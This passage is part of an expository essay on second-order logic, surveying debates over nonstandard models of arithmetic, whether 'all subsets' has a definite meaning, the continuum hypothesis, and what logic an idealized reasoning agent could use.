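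### Infinitely many induction axioms

The defender's second argument appeals to simplicity. If the first-order induction axioms were the basic laws of time, infinitely many separate laws would all happen to be true, which seems very unlikely unless something unifies them, as the single second-order induction axiom would. The defender adds that a mind whose native logic was first-order would see no connection between the first-order axioms and would need separate evidence for each.

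If an agent treats the axioms as independent and gives each one a probability of 0.99, its probability that the first 1,000 are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. For the first 10,000 it is about 2 × 10^(−44). For the whole infinite list it is zero, so no evidence could persuade the agent that all the axioms are true.

But an agent has no reason to treat the axioms as independent, because they all follow one pattern and a short program can print them. If the program is 500 bits long and the agent weights theories as the Solomonoff prior weights programs, the theory gets a weight of 2^(−500), or about 3 × 10^(−151). This is much less than 0.00004, but it is the weight of the entire list, so it does not shrink as the list goes on. If the agent instead treats the axioms as independent, their joint probability falls below this weight after about 34,500 axioms.

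Evidence can also raise the weight of the program. The program implies every axiom with certainty, so each axiom that the agent confirms multiplies the odds in favour of the program, against independence, by 1/0.99. After about 34,500 confirmations, a program that started at 2^(−500) would have caught up with a hypothesis of independence that started near 1. If the agent had given each independent axiom a probability of only one half, 500 confirmations would be enough. (The calculation is idealized, since no observation confirms an induction axiom outright.)

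The sceptic in *Second-Order Logic* makes the same point without the numbers, mentioning "obvious hacks" that give a positive probability to any infinite list of axioms that a program can print, and the defender accepts this. A commenter describes one method, which measures a theory's complexity by the size of the smallest machine that can check whether a sentence is one of its axioms. For a finite list of axioms, this size is roughly the length of the list. For Peano arithmetic it is small, because it is easy to check whether a sentence fits the induction pattern.

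### A single induction axiom in first-order logic

The defender could still object that a program for printing laws does not explain why the laws are true. A unifying axiom might, but such an axiom is also available within first-order logic. Logicians have studied a theory called ACA0, named after its arithmetical comprehension axiom. It has two sorts of variable, one for numbers and one for sets of numbers, and three groups of axioms:

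- The basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication.
- A single induction axiom, worded like Dedekind's but applied only to the sets in the second sort.
- Comprehension: for every formula that quantifies only over numbers, there is a set of exactly the numbers that satisfy it.

Comprehension is also stated as an infinite list of axioms, but finitely many of them imply the rest, because one can build sets with complicated definitions in stages from sets with simpler ones. ACA0 therefore needs only finitely many axioms. The second sort of variable makes this possible, since no finite list of axioms about numbers alone has the same theorems as Peano arithmetic.

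ACA0 and Peano arithmetic prove exactly the same sentences about numbers. The proof has two halves:

1. ACA0 proves everything that Peano arithmetic does, because comprehension and the single induction axiom together give Peano's induction axiom for each formula.
2. ACA0 proves nothing more about numbers. Suppose Peano arithmetic does not prove some sentence S. Then Peano arithmetic has a model in which S is false. Let the second sort consist of every set of numbers that some formula of arithmetic defines in this model, where the formula may mention particular numbers. Comprehension holds because of how we chose the sets. The single induction axiom holds because every set has a formula, and the model satisfies Peano's induction axiom for that formula. The result is a model of ACA0 in which S is still false, so ACA0 does not prove S.

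The construction in the second half works for any model of Peano arithmetic, including the one in which the contradiction-searching machine stops. ACA0 therefore unifies all the induction axioms but still allows the extra moments the defender wanted to exclude. The simplicity argument gives an agent a reason to consider theories that mention sets as well as numbers, but no reason to read "every set" as every subset.

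ACA0 counts as a first-order theory despite its two sorts of variable, because many-sorted logic "stays inside" first-order logic (*Many-Sorted Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). To translate a two-sorted theory into ordinary first-order logic, one adds predicates for "is a number" and "is a set", restricts each quantifier to the objects that satisfy the right predicate, and adds axioms about the predicates. The translation goes back at least to Jacques Herbrand's 1930 dissertation, but his proof that it works had a gap. *Constructive proofs for the standard translation of many-sorted to unsorted predicate logic* (Oddsson 2026) repairs the gap and gives a second proof.

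The name "second-order arithmetic" causes some confusion. Wehr (2013), in *First Order Logic*, quotes the logician Harvey Friedman's remark that second-order arithmetic "is simply a two sorted first order theory". A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue mentions a similar theory, von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory, which is likewise first-order and has induction as a single axiom.

The defender also suggests that people first grasp the compact second-order law and then invent the infinite list to approximate it. The logician Stephen Simpson disputes this kind of history in *second-order logic is a myth*. As far as he can tell, second-order logic played no part in how mathematicians arrived at Peano arithmetic and ZF, and naive thinking about sets and classes would have been enough. Dedekind's 1888 axioms already mention all sets, so the disagreement is partly about whether such informal talk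 counts as second-order logic. Either way, how people discovered the axioms is weak evidence about the laws governing time.

### Landsburg's objection

The economist Steven Landsburg had already criticized *Logical Pinpointing* in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), on the blog The Big Questions. Yudkowsky's post explains numbers to an imaginary logician who has never heard of them. Landsburg thinks no such logician could exist, because anyone who understands logic understands that a proof is a sequence of steps, and anyone who understands sequences already knows a lot about numbers. One reader disagreed, imagining a logician in whose mind axioms drift about and occasionally combine into new truths. This logician would carry out proofs one step at a time without having the concept of a sequence.

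A more serious objection concerns the order of explanation. Yudkowsky equates studying numbers with studying what follows from the axioms. Landsburg replies that logic is supposed to be mechanical, so that we can draw conclusions from the form of sentences without knowing what they mean. Finding out what follows from second-order axioms under full semantics is not mechanical. We have to know what "every property" means before we can say what follows, so the axioms cannot give those words their meaning.

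A computer can check second-order proofs under the usual rules, so Landsburg overstates the point by claiming that no computer can. But no set of rules that a computer can check yields every consequence of the axioms, and that is enough to support the objection.

Landsburg also points out that proving the second-order axioms have only one model requires a good deal of set theory. Yudkowsky has then explained numbers in terms of sets, which mathematicians began to study formally thousands of years after they began studying numbers. Koch and Kirst's computer-checked proof does not avoid the problem, because it uses the logic of the Coq proof assistant, which has its own assumptions about which properties exist.

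In the 2013 dialogue, the sceptic imagines a species that has no concept of "all properties" and no way to invent one. Its members might insist that one model of arithmetic is special, or "fleemer" than the others, but "fleem" means nothing unless something else fixes its meaning. Defining the special model as the smallest does not help if they cannot say what "smallest" means either. Both speakers assume that humans would be better off because humans have second-order logic. On Landsburg's view, the symbols would help us only if "all properties" already had a definite meaning for us.

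Landsburg's solution is that numbers are "out there" and we have direct access to them through intuition. One reader objected that Landsburg credits intuition with great power to grasp numbers but none to grasp properties. The objection is fair, and it is hard to see how either kind of intuition could be built into an agent. But if Landsburg is right about the order of explanation, an agent that expects the contradiction-searching machine to run forever must already understand "finite", and second-order axioms could only express that understanding.

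### What a finite observer could find out

The sceptic also suggests that the problem may never arise in practice, because physics seems to imply that the universe will run out of usable energy before anyone can perform infinitely many computations. If time stopped before some fixed number of steps, a first-order theory could describe it completely. The defender answers that nobody knows this for certain and that an AI should not assume it. The same question would arise for creatures in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that can follow its simple rules forever. The sceptic then proposes that perhaps only finite universes can exist, but the defender objects that first-order logic cannot define "finite".

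One commenter on *Second-Order Logic* asked what evidence would convince anybody that time is nonstandard. If the machine printed a proof of 0 = 1, people would first look for a mistake in the proof and, if they found none, conclude that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. To someone living in nonstandard time, discovering such a nonstandard moment would feel exactly like discovering a contradiction.

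In another commenter's example, we live in a simulation whose operators secretly break every such machine after a trillion steps. Running the machine would then give us no evidence about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

If observation cannot settle the matter, an agent has to rely on its prior. One commenter argued that ordinary time is the simpler hypothesis, and that simple theories that fit past observations tend to keep fitting. The person who had asked about evidence agreed that ordinary time deserves more weight than any particular nonstandard alternative, but saw no reason for it to outweigh all the alternatives combined. The shortest hypothesis of all might be that time is some model of the axioms, without saying which. This is a real difficulty for the commenter's argument if the agent weights hypotheses by length, because the extra clause "and there are no other moments"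 adds bits without changing any prediction for any ordinary time.

A few commenters wanted the dialogue to take ultrafinitism seriously. Ultrafinitists doubt that very large numbers exist, or that statements about them mean anything. In a well-known story, the ultrafinitist Alexander Yessenin-Volpin is asked whether the number 2 is real, then 4, then 8, and so on. He always says yes, but takes longer each time. One commenter reads the story as saying that Yessenin-Volpin counts up to each number before answering, so he would take a very long time to answer for 2^50.

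An AI that avoids second-order concepts could replace "the machine never stops" with "the machine does not stop within a googolplex of steps". But this claim is weaker, and no program can calculate, for every machine, a number of steps after which the machine will never stop if it is still running. Such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

### Whether space contains every point

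The defender makes a parallel argument about space, which looks continuous. Because of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, an agent limited to first-order axioms for the real line could not rule out that a ruler is missing uncountably many points, or that it contains arbitrarily many extra ones. The sceptic asks how anyone could tell, since if a line looks unbroken at every cut we can describe, first-order axioms describe everything we have seen.

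This case seems weaker than the one about time, because someone could witness a machine stopping, whereas no measurement counts the points on a line. Physics also doesn't clearly favour the usual theory of the real numbers. One commenter mentions the logician Robert Solovay's work on set theories without the full axiom of choice, in which every set of real numbers has the kind of well-defined size that physicists need for integration. Physicists could probably work just as well in such a theory.

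Another commenter, a mathematical logician, thinks that physics needs real infinities and that theories which avoid them are too cumbersome to be useful. This commenter considers second-order logic adequate for the best current theories, which require forming the set of all subsets only a few times over. But physicists derive their predictions by ordinary proof and calculation, so they would derive the same ones if "all subsets" had the Henkin reading.

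### The agent's language and the world's structure

One commenter complained that the dialogue conflates the question of which language an AI should reason in with the question of which language best describes the universe. A language could be convenient for reasoning even if the world has a different structure. The commenter wanted an AI that could weigh the evidence for and against a second-order universe much as the two speakers do, whatever logic its designers had given it. On this view, even a strictly first-order reasoner should want to believe that the universe is second-order if it is.

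Another commenter replied that the choice of logic matters less than it seems, because one logic can often represent another. The two-sorted translation supports this for proofs, but it does not preserve full semantics, which the defender's claims about time and space depend on.

The dialogue does not say how to build an agent that respects this difference. When the sceptic asks how, the defender replies, "I'm still working on that part." The sceptic complains that this makes the theory hard to criticize, and predicts that any formal version would look just like believing that one lives inside a first-order set theory. The defender would not be surprised, but would call that "a moral victory for second-order logic", because the agent would be acting as if there were one true collection of numbers and subsets.

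A first-order set theorist who trusts the consistency of set theory acts the same way. To distinguish the two, a formal proposal would have to describe a situation in which they expect different observations or choose different actions, which Yudkowsky's test case does not do.

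## Does "all subsets" have one definite meaning?

To update on evidence, an agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes that evidence. If a hypothesis mentions "all subsets of the real line" and the phrase has several equally good meanings, the hypothesis might make the evidence certain on one meaning and impossible on another. P(E | H) in Bayes' theorem would then have no definite value, and putting the sentence into the hypothesis space would not add a definite hypothesis.

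Indeterminacy would be a more serious problem for the agent than ignorance. An agent that doesn't know whether a mathematical statement is true can divide its probability between the two answers. If the statement is indeterminate, neither answer is correct, and the agent has nothing to be uncertain about. Philosophers disagree about whether "all subsets" of an infinite set has one definite meaning. Their usual test case is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set lies between the whole numbers and the real numbers in size.

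### The continuum hypothesis as a sentence of pure logic

Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis. He described a universe of sets called L, built in stages, where each stage adds only the subsets that a formula can define from earlier stages. The hypothesis is true in L. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. His method, forcing, extends a model of set theory with new sets, and adding enough new sets of whole numbers makes the hypothesis false. (Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.) Florio and Incurvati (2019) point out in *Metalogic and the Overgeneration Argument* that the usual extra axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets called large cardinals exist, do not settle the question.

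Gödel and Cohen both worked by varying which subsets exist, so the hypothesis is a good test of whether "all subsets" is determinate. Second-order logic can also express it without any vocabulary from set theory. One can define two sizes for a property X:

- X has size aleph-1, the smallest uncountable size, if uncountably many things have X and any uncountable collection of them is as large as the whole.
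- X has the size of the continuum if there are operations and an ordering on the things that have X which satisfy the second-order axioms for the real line.

Florio and Incurvati then consider two sentences:

CH2: ∀X (aleph-1(X) ↔ continuum(X))

NCH2: ∀X (aleph-1(X) → ¬continuum(X))

Under full semantics, exactly one of them is valid, or true in every domain. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the two sizes are the same, so CH2 holds everywhere. NCH2 then fails in the domain of real numbers, because the property of being a real number has both sizes. If the hypothesis is false, the sizes differ and NCH2 holds everywhere. CH2 then fails for the real numbers, which have the size of the continuum but not size aleph-1. (NCH2 is not the negation of CH2. In a countable domain both are true, because nothing has either size.)

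The usual rules of proof derive neither sentence.

### Why models of second-order set theory agree about it

Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930 that models of second-order set theory can differ only in height. Set theorists picture the universe of sets as a series of levels. It starts with nothing, each new level consists of all subsets of the level below, and after infinitely many levels one collects everything so far and carries on. Zermelo's theorem comes from comparing two models level by level:

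1. Both models start with nothing, so they match at the bottom.
2. Suppose they match up to some level. Under full semantics, the axioms guarantee that every subset of a set in the model is also in the model. Each model's next level therefore contains every subset of the matching level, so the next levels match too.
3. Where a model collects infinitely many levels, the matches combine into one.
4. The models therefore match until one of them stops. Either they have the same structure, or one is an initial part of the other.

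Väänänen calls such a theory quasi-categorical, because it has at most one model of each size. The possible heights are the strongly inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes too large to reach from below by forming sets of all subsets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Whether a sentence is true can depend on the model's height. For example, "There is an inaccessible cardinal" is false in the shortest model and true in the taller ones.

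The continuum hypothesis is either true in all the models or false in all of them, because every model contains all the levels that the hypothesis concerns. Sets of whole numbers appear just after the first infinite level, and sets of real numbers and the functions that compare their sizes appear a few levels later.

Kreisel used this reasoning to argue that second-order set theory settles the continuum hypothesis, and to reject a comparison between the hypothesis and Euclid's parallel postulate. Second-order axioms for the rest of geometry have some models in which the postulate is true and others in which it is false, so geometers can study both kinds. But the continuum hypothesis has the same truth value in every model of second-order set theory.

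Kreisel's argument does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Väänänen distinguishes knowing that a sentence has a truth value in a structure from knowing what that value is, and notes that mathematicians need to know the value to make progress. But just knowing that there is an answer would already be useful to an agent, because the hypothesis would then be an ordinary unknown.

The weak point is step 2, which uses the phrase "every subset". Schwarz, in *Bacon on higher-order logic*, observes that whether second-order ZFC makes the continuum hypothesis true depends on the "ambient set theory", the theory used to describe the models. The hypothesis has the same truth value in all of Zermelo's models as it has in the surrounding universe. *Categoricty theorems for second-order set theory without powersets* (2025) similarly remarks that categoricity is too easy to obtain when models have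 access to all subsets. Zermelo's theorem thus shows that second-order set theory is at least as determinate, on this question, as the language in which we prove the theorem, so anyone who doubts that "all subsets" is determinate will have the same doubt about the proof.

Schwarz also reports a growing consensus among set theorists that the continuum hypothesis does resemble the parallel postulate. Kreisel's argument cannot refute this view, because its supporters would say that Zermelo's theorem holds separately in each of many universes of sets.

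### Quine and the overgeneration argument

W. V. Quine made the best-known complaint against second-order logic in 1970, when he called it "set theory in sheep's clothing". Sider, in *Boolos*, explains the charge with the formula ∃X Xa, which a defender of second-order logic might read as "a is somehow". Quine takes the formula to mean that there is a set or property to which a belongs, or at least to be true exactly when there is one. If he is right, anyone who uses second-order quantifiers is committed to the existence of sets while claiming to use only logic.

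Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, replies to this argument. "Fido is brown" commits a speaker to Fido, but not to an additional object, brownness. If the word "brown" carries no such commitment, it is unclear why replacing it with a variable should create one. "Fido is somehow" might just be a less specific version of "Fido is brown".

Another version of Quine's charge, known as the overgeneration argument, is that too many sentences count as logical truths in second-order logic. Florio and Incurvati trace the problem to the fact that ZFC proves "CH2 is valid if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true". They think this conflicts with two ways in which logic should be neutral.

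Logic should provide a neutral way to judge disputes about other subjects, but full second-order logic is not neutral about the continuum hypothesis. Suppose two mathematicians accept ZFC and regard full second-order validity as the standard of logical truth, but disagree about the hypothesis. If CH2 is a logical truth, the one who rejects the hypothesis has made a logical mistake; otherwise, the one who accepts it has.

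Logic should also not add new information. The philosopher Carl Hempel compared it to a juice extractor, which gets out only the juice already in the fruit. ZFC alone does not imply the continuum hypothesis, but ZFC plus the claim that CH2 is a logical truth does. That claim therefore adds information and cannot be a logical truth. Assuming that whenever a sentence is a logical truth, the claim that it is one is also a logical truth, CH2 cannot be a logical truth either, even if it is valid.

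The philosopher Alexander Paseau sees no harm in counting CH2 as a logical truth. He compares it to the sentence that if there are two Fs and three Gs, and nothing is both an F and a G, then there are five things that are F or G. This sentence is about numbers, yet first-order logic can express and prove it. Florio and Incurvati reply that we can derive Paseau's sentence from rules nobody disputes, but have no such derivation of CH2.

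Turner has a better reply. He points out that first-order logic has links to set theory too. The argument "all Fs are Gs, all Gs are Hs, so all Fs are Hs" is valid exactly when any subset of a subset of a set is also a subset of that set, yet nobody concludes that the argument's validity depends on set theory. A defender of second-order logic could likewise hold that the continuum hypothesis is true or false because of a prior fact about logic. But the links differ in degree, since people who disagree about sets still agree about which first-order arguments are valid.

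Florio and Incurvati also show that the problem depends on interpreting second-order variables as ranging over sets. They replace the set-theoretic account of validity with one stated in a higher-order language in terms of properties. On some versions, the link between CH2 and the continuum hypothesis disappears, and on others it may no longer threaten neutrality.

None of this shows that "all subsets" is indeterminate. The overgeneration argument even assumes that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and concludes only that second-order logic shouldn't be called "logic". Whatever it is called, it poses a practical problem for an agent designer. Bayesian agents normally have to give every logical truth probability 1. An agent that counted full validity as logical truth would therefore have to be certain of either CH2 or NCH2, but would have no rules of proof for working out which.

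### Simpson's exchange with the defenders

Simpson's remarks about second-order logic as a "myth" come from a 1999 mailing-list debate. Jacques Dubucs had defined the truths of geometry as whatever is true in the unique model of David Hilbert's second-order axioms. Simpson replied that this definition is much too broad, because it makes either the continuum hypothesis or its negation a truth of geometry, "depending on our assumptions about the underlying universe of sets". He thought most geometers would reject it. He preferred Alfred Tarski's elementary geometry, a first-order theory in which one can derive every truth mechanically.

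Two weeks later, Simpson argued to Robert Black, who defends second-order logic, that full second-order logic is not a model of reasoning because it provides no method for getting from premises to conclusions. Simpson also objected that it conceals "massive set-theoretic difficulties", because it has facts about the hierarchy of sets, up to very high levels, built into it. Black had pointed out that pure second-order logic proves almost nothing about which sets exist. It cannot even prove that some set has two members, since a domain might contain only one object.

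Both are right. Second-order logic does not imply that large sets exist, but which of its sentences are valid depends on what large sets are like. Simpson's objection about reasoning is a good argument against building full semantics into a theorem prover, because the prover could not use it. The objection doesn't show that the consequences are indeterminate, because a question can have an answer that no method finds. His remark about "assumptions" is more relevant, since it suggests that there may be no answer independent of the assumptions we choose.

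### Putnam's argument from Skolem's theorem

Hilary Putnam, in *Models and Reality* (1980), argued that nothing we say or do could give "all subsets" a single meaning. The argument uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which guarantees small models for first-order theories:

1. The sentences we accept about sets, together with the way we use them in dealing with the world, have to determine what we mean by "set".
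2. If those sentences have a model, they have a countable one. Some object in that model plays the role of "the set of all sets of whole numbers", but it has only countably many members, so it leaves most sets of whole numbers out. The model still satisfies the sentence "this set is uncountable", because it also lacks the function that would count the members.
3. Measurements do not help. Given assumptions slightly stronger than ZFC, for any countable collection of real numbers, such as the results of all the measurements anyone will ever make, there is a model that contains them and satisfies "every set is in L". The continuum hypothesis is true in that model, even if we suppose that it is really false.
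4. So everything that could fix our meaning is compatible with a model that omits subsets.

One might object that the small model is not what we had in mind, because we mean *all* subsets. Putnam answered that saying so only adds another sentence to the theory, and that sentence has unintended interpretations too. David Lewis replied in 1984 that Putnam had confused a condition on meanings with a statement of that condition. If an interpretation of "all subsets" must leave no subset out, the small model fails that requirement, however it interprets the sentence stating it.

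Lewis's reply is correct about the logic, but it doesn't explain what makes the full interpretation the one we mean. Causes may help explain what words like "cat" mean, since cats affect the people who talk about them, but sets of real numbers don't affect anyone. Lewis thought that some meanings are more natural than others and that words tend to have the natural ones. Perhaps the collection of all subsets is the most natural candidate because it is the largest, but "largest" makes sense only relative to some universe of sets.

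The problem is especially clear for an artificial agent. Its designer can supply axioms, rules of inference and a connection to sensors, but Putnam's argument already allows for these. Turner discusses defining second-order quantifiers as whatever makes a given theory true, much as physicists define a new term through the theory that uses it. But full second-order logic is incomplete, so no list of axioms comes close to fixing a unique meaning. A designer could instead ask for the meaning that makes all and only the full consequences valid, but this would pick out the right meaning only if "full consequences" already had a definite meaning.

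### Väänänen's dilemma

In *Second-order logic and foundations of mathematics* (2001), Väänänen argued that second-order logic cannot combine the benefits of full and Henkin semantics. Under full semantics, its axioms can be categorical, but the claim that they are relies on informal reasoning about all subsets. Under Henkin semantics, we can write out the reasoning in full as proofs from axioms, but those axioms have many different models. He concluded that either way, second-order logic is not very different from first-order set theory and amounts to a large part of it.

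A defender could answer that every formal language eventually relies on informal understanding, since we explain even first-order quantifiers with the words "every" and "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the meaning of any language depends on the language we use to describe it, but says that second-order logic relies more heavily on the background theory. Adding sets to the surrounding universe cannot change which first-order sentences are true in a given structure, but it can change which second-order sentences are true, because some of the new sets may be subsets of the structure's domain.

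In 2012, Väänänen added a difficulty about whether models exist. We can prove from the axioms of second-order logic that any two models of a theory match, but to prove that the theory has a model, we must already assume a structure at least as large. Second-order logic cannot include an axiom saying that the domain is large, because that axiom would be false in every smaller domain. Set theory avoids the problem by assuming an infinite set and building larger ones from it. Väänänen still concluded that mathematicians using either approach justify claims by proving them from axioms, and that it is hard to find any real difference between the two.

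### Hamkins's multiverse

The set theorist Joel David Hamkins went further in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), arguing that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that none of these universes is the real one. On this view, "all subsets" has a definite meaning only within a particular universe.

Hamkins's evidence is the experience of set theorists since Cohen. Forcing can extend any universe of sets to one where the continuum hypothesis is false, by adding many sets of whole numbers. It can then extend that universe to one where the hypothesis is true, by adding a function that matches the real numbers with a set of size aleph-1. He thinks we already know what there is to know about the hypothesis, which is how it behaves across these universes.

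He also argued against what he called the dream solution, in which mathematicians find a new axiom that seems obviously true and prove that it settles the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis is true and in universes where it is false, and both kinds seem to them like genuine set theory. He predicted that they would stop finding the new axiom obvious as soon as they learned that it excluded one kind.

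People who believe in a single universe can accept all the mathematics and reject Hamkins's interpretation of it. If the universe already contains every set, nothing can be added to it. Forcing then either extends small models inside it or describes what an extension would be like if one existed. The experience Hamkins describes is evidence about which set theories mathematicians find coherent, but people can have a vivid and coherent idea of something that does not exist. His argument is stronger as a prediction that no axiom settling the continuum hypothesis will be generally accepted. If the prediction is right, the most an agent could do is take the hypothesis as an extra assumption, whether or not it has a truth value.

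### Shapiro's appeal to mathematical practice

Stewart Shapiro's *Foundations without Foundationalism* (1991) is the fullest defence of second-order logic. Mathematicians talk about *the* natural numbers and *the* real line, and they seem to understand one another. First-order axioms cannot explain this, because they are also true of structures nobody has in mind. When mathematicians use induction, or the principle that every nonempty bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound, they apply it to any set, without checking whether a formula in some fixed language defines it. Shapiro concludes that ordinary mathematics already uses second-order language with its full meaning.

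The critics reply that this language assumes a great deal. Shapiro thinks people are reluctant to accept it partly because of a lingering foundationalism, the hope of rebuilding mathematics on a basis as far beyond rational doubt as possible. He writes that almost everyone has abandoned that hope, so logic doesn't have to be free of mathematical assumptions. Florio and Incurvati therefore count him among those who would answer the overgeneration argument by giving up the neutrality of logic. Simpson, commenting after only a glance at Shapiro's book, called himself one of foundationalism's few remaining supporters.

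Shapiro's argument is strongest where mathematicians agree. They all treat questions about whole numbers as having answers, and no working number theorist studies several rival versions of the number line. Their practice gives much less support to the claim that "all subsets of the real line" has one definite meaning. The same set theorist may assume the continuum hypothesis in one paper and its negation in the next. If mathematical practice fixes the meaning of "all subsets", it may do so well enough for Dedekind's axioms but not for CH2.

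### Boolos's plural reading

George Boolos proposed in 1984 that we read second-order quantifiers as plurals, saying "there are some things such that …" instead of "there is a set X such that …". He remarked that someone who eats some Cheerios is not eating a set. Plurals are part of ordinary English, and we understand them without set theory.

They also say things that first-order logic cannot, as in the sentence "some critics admire only one another". With A(x, y) for "x admires y" and the domain restricted to critics, it becomes

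∃X [∃x X(x) ∧ ∀x ∀y (X(x) ∧ A(x, y) → X(y) ∧ x ≠ y)]

David Kaplan proved that no first-order sentence is equivalent to this one by reinterpreting A(x, y) as "x is 0, or x is the successor of y". The formula then means that there are some numbers, none of them 0, such that the predecessor of each is also one of them. This is false of the ordinary natural numbers, because counting down from any number reaches 0. It is true of every nonstandard model of arithmetic, because the extra numbers don't include 0 and the predecessor of each is another extra number. If a first-order sentence had the same meaning, we could add its negation to the axioms of arithmetic and exclude all nonstandard models, which the compactness theorem rules out.

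The plural reading also works when no set contains all the things in question. For example, there is no set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, since such a set would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. But we can say without contradiction that there are some sets such that a set is one of them exactly if it is not a member of itself.

Boolos thus has a good answer to Quine's charge that second-order logic is set theory in disguise. His reading is less useful against Putnam. To recover full semantics, "some numbers" has to cover every selection of numbers, including those nobody could describe. A sceptic can ask what in our use of plurals guarantees this. Salvatore Florio and Øystein Linnebo argued in 2016 that plural logic also has Henkin-style interpretations, so plurals do not make the quantifiers determinate.

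Turner raises the same problem for a proposal by Agustín Rayo and Stephen Yablo, who read second-order quantifiers as adverbs. "Scooby and Shaggy are somehow related" does not seem to mention an object called a relation. But full semantics requires a relation for every collection of triples, including one that holds only of Scooby, Shaggy and Velma, in that order. It is unclear whether the ordinary word "somehow" covers a relation like that.

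Andrew Bacon, whose book on higher-order logic Schwarz discusses, would resist this demand. He writes in a comment on Schwarz's post that higher-order generalizations don't need a domain to range over, and that their logical connections to their instances are enough to explain them. Schwarz finds it hard to see how these connections could give an expression its meaning. They let someone infer a generalization's instances, but not whether CH2 is true.

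### Can the sceptic talk about "all models"?

Some defenders of full semantics think the sceptic's position undermines itself. The sceptic says that a Henkin interpretation leaves out some subsets, but this makes sense only if there is a fact about which subsets there are. Putnam likewise describes a model as countable, but we can see that it is countable only from a larger universe that contains a function counting its elements.

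Black made this objection precise in 2012. Everyone in the debate accepts that second-order logic has no complete proof system. Black takes this to mean that the second-order validities form a definite set that no program can list. He asked how someone who denies that the set is definite could state the theorem, and told respondents to avoid phrases like "any model" unless they were sure these did not presuppose what was in doubt.

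In *second-order logic once again*, Watkins (2012) answered that the sceptic can work entirely within ZFC. ZFC can define "second-order model" and "valid sentence", and it can prove that every sound system of checkable rules misses some valid sentence. This theorem holds on any understanding of sets that satisfies ZFC, whether or not the continuum hypothesis also holds. The sceptic only has to accept the axioms, not single out one understanding as correct.

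This seems to answer Black's question, because a theorem whose words have many acceptable meanings can still hold on all of them. Putnam's argument can take a similar form, by showing that the believer's own set theory provides unintended interpretations of the believer's words. But a sceptic who gives this answer cannot say that there is a definite totality of all subsets which human language fails to pick out. The most the sceptic can say is that whenever someone claims to have described all subsets, the description also fits a universe with different ones. The sceptic also relies on definite notions of "formula" and "proof", which depend on the idea of a finite string, so the position is more stable if the natural numbers are determinate even though "all subsets" is not.

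### How much depends on the surrounding set theory

Recent work has clarified which parts of second-order logic depend on the universe of sets. One question goes back to Abraham Fraenkel in 1928. A second-order theory is complete if it settles every second-order sentence in its vocabulary, and categorical if it fits only one structure. Fraenkel's question is whether every complete theory is categorical. Rudolf Carnap claimed to have proved that it is, but his proof contained an error.

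A complete second-order theory does not always describe just one structure up to isomorphism. There are more sizes of domain than there are theories, so two domains of different sizes must satisfy exactly the same second-order sentences. For complete theories with finitely many axioms, the answer depends on the assumptions about sets, as *On the Categoricity of Complete Second-Order Theories* (Saarinen, Väänänen and Woodin, 2025) shows by combining earlier results by Robert Solovay with new ones.

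| Assumption about the universe of sets | Complete theories with finitely many axioms |
|---|---|
| Every set is in L | All are categorical |
| L, extended by aleph-1 new sets of whole numbers | Some with a countable model are not categorical |
| Projective determinacy, which follows from large cardinals | All those with a countable model are categorical |
| The axiom (*), which makes the continuum hypothesis false | Some with a model of size aleph-1 are not categorical |

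Projective determinacy concerns infinite games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers. It implies that one player has a winning strategy whenever the winning condition is definable by quantifying over whole numbers and sets of them.

An older example by Miklós Ajtai shows how adding a single set can make a difference. In L, any two countable structures (with finitely many relations) that satisfy the same second-order sentences are isomorphic. Forcing can add a new set of whole numbers, G. We can then build two structures. The first consists of the whole numbers in their usual order, together with every set that differs from G by only finitely many numbers. The second is built the same way from the set of whole numbers not in G.

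The two structures are different, but no second-order sentence distinguishes them. If a sentence is true of the structure built from G, some finite amount of information about G guarantees it. We can make the complement of G fit the same information by changing it at finitely many places. This doesn't change the structure built from the complement, because that structure already includes every finite variation of it. So the sentence is also true of the structure built from the complement.

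For theories with uncountable models, even large cardinals don't settle whether a complete, finitely axiomatized theory must be categorical. Saarinen and colleagues show that forcing can turn any universe into one where some complete, finitely axiomatized theory with a model of size aleph-1 is not categorical. Forcing can also produce a universe where every such theory is categorical. Even the existence of an algorithm can depend on which sets there are. Väänänen mentions that ZFC cannot decide whether a program could determine every truth about the uncountable ordering ω2 in the fragment of second-order logic that quantifies over sets but not relations.

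Those who believe in a single universe of sets can still say that all these questions have definite answers, and that the real universe satisfies only one row of the table, though we don't yet know which. But the results count against using second-order logic to avoid difficult questions about sets, because whether its most complete descriptions pick out a single structure is itself a difficult question about sets.

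The results also suggest that the doubt is less serious for sets of whole numbers than for sets of real numbers. Väänänen cites Hugh Woodin's theorem that, given large cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth of any second-order sentence about the whole numbers. Forcing can still change the truth of the continuum hypothesis, because it quantifies over sets of real numbers. A designer who accepts large cardinals therefore has some reason to treat a hypothesis about "every set of whole numbers" as definite while doubting one about "every set of real numbers". Hamkins's evidence from the continuum hypothesis applies only to the second kind of hypothesis, but Putnam's argument applies to both because it doesn't depend on forcing.

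## Could the natural numbers be definite even if "all subsets" is not?

The sentence ∃s T(e, n, s), "program e stops on input n", presupposes much less than the continuum hypothesis does. It quantifies only over numbers, each of which encodes a finite record. If "finite" has a definite meaning, the sentence has a definite truth value, even if "every set of real numbers" is vague. An agent could then treat whether a program stops as a definite fact it may not know, and still doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value.

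Set theory gives this middle position some support. Hamkins and Yang (2013), in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, point out that a universe of sets shares its arithmetical truths with Gödel's universe L inside it and with any universe that forcing produces from it. The techniques used to prove the continuum hypothesis independent of set theory therefore cannot change the truth of any sentence about the natural numbers. But compactness can, because it produces models with extra numbers. A defender of the middle position has to explain what rules those models out without appealing to "all subsets".

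### Where Feferman drew the line

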